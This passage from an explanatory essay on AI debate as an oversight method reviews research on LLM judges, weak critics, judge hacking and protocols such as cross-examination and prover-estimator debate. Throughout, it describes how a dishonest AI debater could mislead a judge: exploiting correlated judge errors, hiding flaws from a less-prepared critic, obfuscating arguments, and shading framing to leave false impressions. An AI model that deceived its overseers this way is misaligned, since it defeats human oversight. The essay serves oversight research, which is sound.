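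Wang found that a judge can be much more capable than the model it judges and still be unsafe. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller model, in both size and measured ability, than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger model. Yet the smaller model reached the halfway point about 3.5 times sooner. The quality of the judge seemed to matter more than its lead. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effects of quality and lead, and none of the pairings was a clean test of a judge weaker than the model it judged.

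Better judges still have biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that when two answers swapped places, the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time, and stronger MiniMax models 12% to 15% of the time. Adding harmless padding to an answer also swayed the stronger models less, but it still swayed them in roughly 13% of cases. The August researchers suspect that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent.

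Hiding the judge's identity does little to prevent this, because a debater can learn from its scores without knowing who gives them. A developer could instead train debaters with one judge and keep another for the final decision. The second judge would also help detect hacking, since a rise in the first judge's approval but not the second's would be a warning sign. The August researchers suggest something similar for tasks without clear answers, using a stronger judge kept out of training as a substitute for the truth.

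This works only if the second judge makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by a judging model called Jev. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was the same wrong answer. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, since Jev and the median verdict both disagreed with it. But if most are real errors, a debater could prepare for a hidden judge by practising on any of the others.

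Shared errors limit juries in the same way. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is no better than one judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports the correlation between jurors on a scale where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for jurors drawn from one Qwen3 model and about 0.7 for MiniMax jurors. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent errors would predict. The language-model juries in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* were never significantly better than the best single judge.

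People seem to benefit more from juries. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes, weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest of any of their human protocols. Simple voting reached 62.5%. Letting the judges discuss the debate before deciding added nothing. The researchers calculated the voting results from decisions they had already collected.

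Juries of AI models did not improve significantly when the researchers enlarged them from three members to seven. Discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 slightly lowered their accuracy, from 50.9% to 48.1%, while discussion among seven varied models raised it from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the uniform juries, jurors in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, while in the varied juries they gave up wrong answers more often. The varied jurors also had different personas, so it isn't clear whether the mixture of models caused the difference.

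A developer with several judges must also choose how to turn their verdicts into a reward. Suppose a misleading style of argument fools two judges out of five. If the developer picks one judge at random for each debate, the style wins 40% of the time, and training may reinforce it. If the majority decides, the style never wins. If each debater's reward is its share of the votes, the style gets 0.4, and a debater that learns to fool a third judge gets more. Rewarding vote share, as the August researchers did with eight verdicts from one judge, makes training smoother, but with a jury it would also let a debater win over the majority gradually. Majority rule removes those intermediate rewards, much as the early attacks on strong chess programs stalled because they had no wins to learn from. None of the jury experiments trained debaters against the jury, so they don't show how long a majority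 would resist that training.

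## When the critic is weaker than the debater it answers

A debater that has misled the judge can still lose if the critic finds the flaw, explains it in terms the judge can follow, and gets the judge to verify it. Suppose a critic finds 70% of the flaws in the work it reviews and explains 90% of those clearly, and the judge confirms 80% of the ones it explains. The judge will reject 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about half, of the flawed work. If the critic has time to find only 20% of the flaws, that share falls to 14%, even if the critic explains them just as well.

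Too little preparation also weakens the critic's explanation. A critic with no time to test a suspicion can only report it as a suspicion, and the payment system's author can reply that it has run thousands of tests.

Researchers have given one party in a debate more ability, information, opportunity to check claims, or optimization than another, but none have varied preparation alone. In most of their experiments the debaters were equally strong and only the judge was weaker, so the evidence about weak critics is largely indirect.

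### Debaters who have read what the judge has not

Most early experiments created an information gap by asking questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, recount that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in the first tests, which had human debaters and only one or two turns. Debate worked better when Michael and colleagues recruited skilled human debaters.

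*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing passage. This makes refutation unusually easy, because the critic can find the flaw by rereading the story and the judge has to check only a few lines. Michael and colleagues cautioned that debate might work differently on questions that draw on much larger bodies of knowledge. They also thought some debates might end in stalemate because both sides' best arguments were too complex for the judge.

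In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Their strongest debaters drafted 16 arguments at a time and kept the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. This counts against the worry that persuasive skill favours the liar, although both debaters improved together. In consultancy, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. Julian Michael pointed out in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that consultancy was a weak baseline because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

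Kenton and colleagues then asked whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but is less capable. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, however, debate clearly helped only when the judge could not see the source text, and it brought little or no benefit when the judge had equal information. Choosing the best of several arguments also had little effect on the judge's accuracy.

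In one version, a debater chose which answer to defend, as the author of the payment system does, and an opponent had to defend the other. Without the opponent, the judge was as easily convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. Adding the opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the debater had chosen the right answer and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. This is a good argument for having a critic, although the critic here was the same model as the debater.

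### A judge with a few questions to spend

The April 2026 experiment with fictional worlds, described earlier, varied the judge's checking budget. The dishonest debater won the following shares of debates:

| Questions the judge could ask | 70-billion-parameter judge | 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

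Allowing two questions made both judges worse. When the larger judge could ask twenty, the dishonest debater won none of 39 debates, but a true win rate of 7% could still produce that result. Twenty questions were therefore probably better than two, but these figures don't show whether they were better than none. The smaller judge ran out of room for text before it could ask twenty.

Some of the new errors came from the model that answered the questions. In one debate, the text recorded that a party had paid a penalty but did not mention any dispute. The judge asked whether the text said the party had paid "without dispute", and the model answered no when it should have said that the text did not address this. Such mistakes, which discredited true claims by the honest debater, accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors. About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors came from reading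 too much into true but irrelevant claims.

A proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers seek funding, would repeat the experiment with a better answering model and larger debaters. The proposal acknowledges that the whole effect may be an artefact of the experiment's design. But even with a better answering model, a judge could still use its questions on claims that do not matter. A well-prepared debater can offer many claims that will pass any check, and a critic that has not found the flaw cannot tell the judge where to look instead.

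### Rating judges and debaters like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured gaps in ability with the Elo system that chess players use. If an overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and wins one game in eleven when it is rated 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues gave each language model one rating as an overseer and another as the system trying to defeat oversight. They compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

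In their debates, the judge was the overseer and won by picking the correct answer. On three of the four question sets, more capable models were better judges but no harder to judge as debaters. On the fourth, capability made little difference in either role. In each test a single model argued both sides, so the results don't show how a weaker honest debater would fare against a more capable dishonest one.

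Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger, allowing for intermediate models that each oversee the next. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games. Debate scores higher mostly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. On this estimate, a judge facing debaters 400 points stronger would do barely better than guessing. The figure is an extrapolation, since the general ratings of all the models they tested spanned only 274 points.

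Another of the games is closer to the payment example. A model altered a program so that it gave a wrong output on one chosen input, and the overseer inspected the code without any debate. More capable models produced more alterations that worked, but their working alterations were no more likely to escape notice. This counts against the idea that general ability is enough to hide a flaw. However, the programs were small, and the alterations were often obvious to a person. A flaw in a change to sixty files would be much less likely to be obvious.

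### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at what the critic contributes. The proposer and critic were the same model and the judge was a weaker one, so the gap between the debaters and the judge was again in ability. The proposer solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and the critic read the solution and said whether it agreed and why.

The judges' scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, raising macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points, mainly because judges endorsed fewer wrong answers.

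Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. In the pairs that benefited from debate, judges who saw a critic did their own checking in 91–100% of these transcripts. In one of the other pairs, the judge did so in 67–82% of transcripts without a critic and only 16–31% with one. With only five pairs, the researchers could not separate these two conditions from the models' general ability.

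Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs that benefited, removing the later speeches left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. This suggests that if a critic with little preparation has found nothing by its opening statement, the later speeches are unlikely to make up for it. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not produce the same gain, so one independent critique helped more than extra advocacy.

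*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. In one of those five, though, the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer, scoring 0.750 without any argument and 0.746 after a full debate. The proposer's defence of its answer had lowered the score to 0.682, and the critic only brought it back to about where it started.

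Judges also relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably err more on hard questions, which explains some of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without scrutiny.

If so, a poorly prepared critic can be worse than none. Suppose the engineer reviewing the payment code would catch 40% of flaws alone, 90% when the critic points them out, and 15% when the critic has approved the code. If the critic finds a share f of the flaws, the engineer catches 0.9f + 0.15(1 − f) of them, which is more than 40% only if f is more than a third. Below that, the critic's approval makes the engineer miss more flaws than its objections help catch.

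A commenter on the post objected that the format was not adversarial debate, because the critic could agree, and was closer to a grader with extra steps. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. This limits what the results show about a critic whose opponent is trying to mislead the judge, but the format is a fair model of ordinary code review.

The weakest judges may do better without an adversarial exchange. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreements step by step towards a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average and worsened stronger judges' results by about 3%. A consensus could be risky if one consultant were much better prepared, because the other might defer to it. Debate can also help judges who are much less able than the debaters.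 Carro and colleagues consider this gap in ability to be largest in their study for human non-experts and small open models, yet the humans gained from debate.

### Choosing the best of many statements

A July 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment describes the experiment that comes closest to unequal preparation. The researchers controlled how much each side could optimize its statements. For every problem, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge read the exchanges and gave a probability that the solution was correct.

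They then used best-of-n selection, which imitates a debater that drafts n statements and uses the most successful one. The proposer keeps the solution that the judge rates highest, and the critic keeps the critique that lowers the rating most. If a pool of N statements is ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the chance of selecting the statement with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

In a pool of 50 statements, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. The researchers could raise n for the proposer and leave it at 1 for the critic, or raise it for both.

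Suppose the judge, seeing only the solutions, scores a wrong one at 90% and a right one at 80%. The proposer selects the wrong one. If a critique lowers the wrong solution's score to 30% and the right one's to 60%, the proposer selects the right one. The study measured this effect as proposer accuracy, the chance that the selected solution is correct.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered with a single word. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in the proof-checking language Lean). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet sometimes solved but usually did not. Generating all the statements cost about $500 per question, which explains the small sample.

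Best-of-10 selection raised accuracy by 20–40% in some settings, but selecting for the judge's approval alone had different effects on different tasks. It raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, the judge approved more of the selected solutions but fewer of them were correct, which is judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the Lean proofs, a critic also reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal increased the judge's approval and lowered the accuracy of the selected proofs.

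Longer exchanges also use more computation, so the researchers compared debate with a proposer that had no critic but could use the same amount of text to reason. Debate still did better on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but not on the proofs.

These results are compatible with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing, because their judges assessed ordinary answers, while the judge in the July study assessed answers selected for how well they persuaded it. More rounds may help mainly when answers are selected this way. Similarly, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that a rebuttal helped more when the judge was weak.

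### What happened when only the proposer optimized

Optimizing the critic as well as the proposer made no detectable difference overall. A proposer that chose among ten solutions was about as accurate when it faced an unselected critique as when it faced a critic that chose among ten critiques. Taken at face value, this counts against the worry about unequal preparation.

But the proposer was free to choose a correct solution, and it often did when it had more solutions to choose from. A dishonest debater committed to a wrong answer would use the same advantage to find a better defence of it. The study was also too small to detect modest effects, and the questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to make a difference. Reinforcement learning against a judge also allows a debater to learn a trick on one question and reuse it on others, which best-of-n selection cannot show.

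The average also hid differences between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, a more heavily optimized critic improved accuracy because it was better at producing numerical counterexamples. In one, the program has to calculate the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a tree, starting from the centre. The proposed program used a formula that matched the published example but was wrong in general.

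The researchers published a weak and a strong critique of this program. Both tried a tree with two points next to the centre, for which the formula gives 6. The weak critique also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work there, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The strong critique calculated 4 and presented this as a counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5: one step out, one step back and, on average, three more to reach the other point. The case does refute the formula, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it accepted a wrong calculation to get there. A judge that misses such an error could also accept a false counterexample to a correct program.

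On another problem, optimizing the critic reduced accuracy. Even the strongest critique included no input on which the program failed. The critic tried two inputs, found that the program handled both correctly, and still claimed that a more complicated one would break it. Selecting the most persuasive critique cannot help much if none of the candidates identifies the flaw. Extra preparation could help, because the critic might use the time to run the program on thousands of inputs.

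The study may also understate the value of preparation because the researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Critics often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had grown suspicious. A critic that had prepared could have discarded the mistaken objections before speaking.

One contributor reported in a follow-up comment that averaging the judge's ratings over several critiques improved accuracy a great deal, while selecting the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. The null result therefore applies to making a critic more persuasive, not to consulting it more often. For the payment system, the average verdict after ten separate reviews may be a better guide than the verdict after the most alarming one, unless the reviews all miss the same flaw.

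## Commitment, disclosure and cross-examination

A critic may miss a flaw because the author reveals its analysis piece by piece and chooses when to reveal each part. Several proposed rules remove that choice. Some require a debater to commit to its answers before it knows which ones it will need, and others require it to write out its whole case at the start.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguous claims in their physics debates. In one debate, about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The ice does sink into the space that the bubble had taken up below the waterline. The ice alone then displaces more water than before, but the total displacement stays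 the same.

The argument works only if "displacement" changes meaning halfway through. If the word refers to the ice alone, displacement increases but nothing spills. If it refers to the ice and air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could adopt whichever meaning made the half under attack true. Honest debaters had only 250 characters to explain the switch, and judges often failed to follow.

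Cross-examination forces the debater to choose a meaning:

1. Whenever a debater makes a claim, raises an objection or answers a question, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent can ask the saved copy a short question. The copy sees nothing that has happened since.
3. The opponent can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to use. This takes none of the judge's time.
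4. In place of an argument, the opponent can show the judge the question and answer, and point out any contradiction.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" covers the air or only the ice. The honest debater then attacks the step from displacement to spilling if the copy says only the ice, or the claim that displacement increases if the copy includes the air. If the copy avoids the question, the honest debater can rephrase it and, if that fails, show the judge the evasive answers. The copy cannot pick the convenient meaning because it doesn't know which half of the argument the honest debater is attacking. Under the rules, the judge must also assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so strong evidence of a lie decides the debate.

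The payment system's author could use the same trick by claiming that the new code "handles approvals one at a time". This might be true of each server but false of the whole system, because two servers can approve transfers at the same time. A saved copy of the author would have to commit to one of these meanings without information about which test the critic had run.

Cross-examination therefore helps against a debater that has prepared several incompatible defences and waits to see which one it needs. It helps less against a debater that has used its fifty hours to prepare a single consistent false account, because every saved copy will give the same answers. Barnes and colleagues argued that the honest debater could then attack the flaw in that account directly, but this assumes the honest debater can find the flaw.

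They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice but gave no win rates. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium. A debater gains by agreeing with its own earlier copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, even though the opponent is a copy of the same model. If they are right, that would be a problem for any safety case that depends on training reaching an equilibrium.

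### The gain from PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can settle. Without it, debate can settle only problems in PSPACE, partly because the debaters must be able to describe any stage of a computation within the transcript. If a computation's memory is too large for that, a dishonest debater can describe each stage vaguely and reinterpret the description later, as in the iceberg debate.

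Cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. The number of steps in the check may double each time the question grows by one bit, and the proof may also be exponentially long. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it is larger.

Suppose the dispute is about the result of a computation with about a trillion (2⁴⁰) steps. If the dishonest debater has settled on a value for every digit at every stage, its account must contain a step that does not follow from the one before. The honest debater finds which half of the account contains such a step, challenges that half, and repeats this. After 40 halvings, the dispute is about a single step, with few enough digits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater now changes one of those digits, the honest debater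 asks a copy of it from the start of the debate for the same digit and shows the judge the contradiction.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that each knows everything the other knows. Barnes and colleagues justified the second assumption by pointing out that the debaters are copies of one model. The honest debater needs to know what its opponent knows to choose the right half, because it has to predict how its opponent would answer an enormous number of questions it never asks.

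Unequal preparation breaks the second assumption. The author and critic of the payment system are also copies of one model, but the critic has not seen the author's fifty hours of work and cannot predict its answers. Suppose the author's account contains 10,000 details and one is false. A critic that knows both the account and the truth needs to ask only one question, but a critic that has to learn the account by asking, and has time for 200 questions, has a 2% chance of reaching the false detail if it chooses at random. Its chances improve if it can guess which details are likely to be false, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will win.

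Barnes also described the hope for debate in terms of an even contest, saying in the interview with Filan (2021) that the outlook is poor in general if people do not slightly favour the truth when two agents are equally matched. This does not address what happens when the agents are unequally matched.

People cannot save copies of themselves, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for human debaters to use. The first directly corrects unequal knowledge. A debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the relevant round, where the opponent confirms the answer and the debate continues. Once a debate ends without another surprise, both sides must have been able to predict the answers they relied on. But the rule depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

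In the second substitute, each debater has a teammate who leaves the room. If a debater suspects that the opponent has changed an answer to suit the current argument, the opponent's teammate answers the same question after reading only the earlier part of the debate. The challenger's teammate then sees both answers, and the challenger's team wins if that teammate can tell which one came from the opponent's teammate. A reader objected that a random guess would be right half the time, so a team that expected to lose should always challenge. The researchers had not tested this version.

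### Writing out the whole argument first

Cross-examination makes a debater commit to answers that nobody has yet seen. Under the reader's proposal on *Debate update*, mentioned earlier, both sides would first write out their whole case. If the honest debater then quotes a claim and says it is unsupported, the opponent has to point to the sentences that support it.

As Barnes replied, this works only for arguments short enough to write down, which is the MA limit described earlier. It stops the author from surprising the critic, but the author still has the advantage of having had more time. At the earlier rate of 100 steps in half an hour, the critic would need fifty hours to check a 10,000-step argument. Several copies of the critic could share the reading, but the total work would be the same.

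Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed in 2023, is a formal version of this idea. The debate concerns the result of an agreed procedure, and each step of the procedure is either mechanical or calls for a human judgement. In its simplest form, the protocol has three stages:

1. The author carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. The critic names one step that it believes is wrong, along with the earlier results that the step depends on.
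3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that one step, asking a person if necessary. The critic wins if the step is wrong, and the author wins if it is right.

If the procedure takes T steps, an honest debater on either side always wins with work at most proportional to T log T, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

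Correct steps cannot lead to a false result, so even with unlimited computation, a dishonest author must write down at least one wrong step. The critic finds that step by repeating the procedure and comparing results. In the prime-counting game, Alice could hide her error because she stated only totals and Bob could not count. Here she would have to write out the whole count, and Bob would have time to repeat it.

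For the payment system, the author might write 10,000 steps explaining why the code is safe. The critic might then point to the step claiming that a transfer stays locked until its approval is complete, and the engineer would read only that step and the two or three that support it.

The critic's share is much larger, because T is the length of the whole job. The theorem protects a critic that can carry out the whole procedure, however much more preparation the author has had, but not one that has time for only a hundredth of the steps and may never reach the wrong one. The limit of "polynomial effort" means the critic won't need a search that would take longer than the age of the universe, but it could still need a fifty-hour review.

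Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version that can reduce this burden. The author proposes a solution and argues that it is correct, and T covers only the work of checking that argument. The critic does not have to repeat the author's search for a good design. If the argument for the payment code needed only 500 steps, the critic could check it in two and a half hours, which is still five times the half-hour it has.

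### When human judgements vary

People often disagree about whether a step is acceptable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the author excludes one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the critic disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people. The author wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

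This version works only if small errors in individual judgements have a limited effect on the result. An average over many survey answers meets this condition, but a calculation that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd does not. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number K. If every judgement's probability changes by up to one percentage point, the final probability changes by less than K percentage points.

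A fixed number of human judgements can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would need about 20 million responses to settle a disputed step. The constants serve the proof and nobody would choose them for practical use, but they show that the result is far from a working procedure. The honest debater is also guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, down from 100%, though repeating the debate and taking the majority result would raise it.

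The most demanding requirement is still the complete written argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a very capable model may do useful computations that can't be recorded at a manageable length in a form humans can check. They also leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions, which is the weakness that judge hacking exploits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the method as solving only limited classes of problems.

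### Commitment without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether two AI models will have equal abilities and whether one of them will be truthful. They replace the two debaters with a single model, the prover, which claims that a long computation gives a certain result. The computation relies on many answers from a source such as human judgement, and the aim is for the judge to check only a few of them.

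If the judge asked for only those few, the prover could adapt the rest of its account to fit the questions. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover send checksums at the start. A checksum is a short code calculated from a longer text, and it shows whether the text has changed. The prover later has to show that its account matches the checksums, so it is largely tied to its original answers, even though the judge has not read them all.

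With only one debater, unequal preparation is no longer an issue. However, the version designed for human judgement requires a robust computation, meaning one whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. Random spot checks work well for such computations, but the claim that the payment system is safe is not robust. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no single-prover method of this general kind can work for every computation.

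### What an honest author can still choose

A complete and accurate record still leaves the author some freedom. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that a debater can often choose which correct claims to present and how to frame and order them, and still win. They analysed the version of doubly-efficient debate with uncertain judgements. Since the judge tolerates small errors, the author can shift each estimate slightly in one direction. Each shift reveals very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

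Holland and colleagues analyse a debater that uses this freedom to convey something about a question the debate is not meant to settle. The debater that wrote the payment system could win a debate about sound code while giving the engineer too favourable an impression of a related change due next week. If it had studied the engineer beforehand, it could choose the impressions worth creating. Holland and colleagues propose checking groups of successive rounds for a persistent lean. This leaves less room for such shading but does not eliminate it, and it gives the judge more work. Their result is mathematical, and they did not test whether such shading would influence a real reader.

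*Computational Complexity Theory*, another UK AI Security Institute research agenda, treats a similar freedom as an open problem. One idea is to accept an answer only if its text produces a particular hash value, so that the author has few texts to choose from. But the author could keep rewording its preferred answer until the text produced that value. If one text in 1,000 qualified, this would take about 1,000 attempts, which an author with hours to prepare could easily make.

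### How courts, debate tournaments and chess limit surprise

Courts have long had to deal with experts whose analysis an opponent cannot evaluate on the spot. In US federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify must normally provide a written report giving every opinion, the reasons for it and the data considered. Unless the court sets other dates, the report is due at least 90 days before trial, and the other side then has 30 days to respond with a rebuttal expert. The other side's lawyers can also question the expert under oath before trial, usually for no more than seven hours. A side generally cannot use anything it failed to disclose.

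The sworn transcript partly substitutes for a saved copy. If the expert gives a different answer at trial, the opposing lawyer can read out the earlier one. But the lawyer cannot put new questions to a transcript, and the expert has had months to work out how to explain any change.

These rules give both sides access to the same finished analysis, but a richer party can still afford better experts and more of their time. It can also consult several experts and call only the one whose conclusions it likes. The rules protect most draft reports from disclosure. Under a similar rule for AI debate, the critic would see the author's final argument but not the failed designs or the tests the author chose not to mention.

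The evidence that disclosure works is mainly lawyers' opinions. In 1997 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed lawyers about a related rule requiring both sides to exchange basic information early in a case. Among those who thought the rule had made a difference, far more said it had made outcomes fairer than said it had made them less fair. Such a survey cannot show whether courts reached the right answer more often, because there is usually no independent record of who was right.

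In American competitive debate, many teams publish the arguments and evidence they have already used on a shared website. Large schools could always send people to watch their rivals and take notes, and publication gives small schools the same information. But large schools still have more people to write replies, and a team can keep a new case secret until its first use. Support for the practice rests largely on the experience of coaches and competitors.

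Publication also gives a team's opponents a fixed target to prepare against, as KataGo's attackers had. In AI debate, it therefore matters which side has to disclose. A critic can prepare against an argument the author has published, but if the critic publishes the tests it plans to run, the author can write code that passes those tests and fails others. Courts recognize the value of going second when they let a rebuttal expert respond to a finished report.

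Chess960, a chess variant that Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996, reduces the value of preparation without requiring players to reveal any of it. A random draw arranges the pieces behind the pawns, and both players get the same arrangement. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks, which leaves 960 possible starting positions. Players learn the position shortly before the game, so memorized openings are of little use.

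Drawing the starting position at random does not remove differences in general skill, and some positions favour White more than others. In the final of the first official Fischer random world championship, in 2019, Wesley So beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion at ordinary chess, by 13.5 points to 2.5. Losing their opening preparation might affect players unequally, but one match is not enough to distinguish this effect from form on the day.

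A judge could copy the idea by choosing at random where a debate begins. Any starting position will do in chess as long as the game is fair, but a critic in oversight needs to reach a particular flaw. Starting at a random file among the sixty would disrupt the author's plans, but only one debate in sixty would begin at the faulty file.

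## Protocols under which arguments that cannot be checked lose

Under the rules described so far, a critic has to find the flaw in an argument to win. Two newer protocols drop that requirement. Under them, a debater gains nothing from an argument if neither side can tell which part of it is wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements of a debate-based plan, and both protocols are attempts to provide one.

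### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in June 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. A prover, Alice, defends an answer. An estimator, Bob, says how likely each part of her argument is to be true, and he never has to name a mistake. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
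2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round.
5. After a set number of rounds, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

Alice scores by predicting which way Bob's estimates are wrong. Her reward in each round is

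w × s × (m − p)

Here p is Bob's estimate for the current claim, and w is the stake for the round. The value of s is 1 if Alice called the estimate too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. To find m, the system draws each new subclaim as true or false, using the probabilities Bob has just given. It sets m to 1 if those values would make the claim true and to 0 if not. In the last round, m is the judge's verdict. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

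Suppose Bob gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, then gives its subclaims probabilities that together imply 90%. Alice gains 0.2w on average if she said 70% was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. The stakes grow from round to round, so Bob loses more from an inconsistency that Alice exposes late than he could have gained earlier. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger the more closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

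### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. The factoring example has this form. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives another example, in which a code change puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the person who wrote it doesn't know where they are.

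Bob can give every subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If he treated the ten as independent, his estimates would imply a 35% chance that all ten are true, which would contradict his view that the main claim is false. He avoids this by making each estimate depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true. He gives the first subclaim 90%, the second 8/9 if the first is true, and so on down to zero for the last if the other nine are true. Every draw from these estimates contains exactly one false subclaim, so they imply that the main claim is false.

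Alice now has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If she calls a 90% estimate too low and the judge rules on the subclaim immediately, she gains 0.1w nine times out of ten and loses 0.9w the tenth time. Her average gain is zero, and calling the estimate too high does no better. If she splits the chosen subclaim into ten again, Bob can give each new one a 99% chance. With q subclaims per round, his estimate for a true one is off by 1/q after one round and 1/q² after two.

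In the factoring example, the critic had to choose which interval to attack and lost the debate because it did not know where the flaw was. Here Alice has to choose, so she loses if she does not know where the flaw is.

### Arguments sturdy enough to win

This rule would be useless if Bob could defeat every true claim the same way, by expressing a little doubt about each part. Whether he can depends on how much small doubts about the parts affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument ρ-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε.

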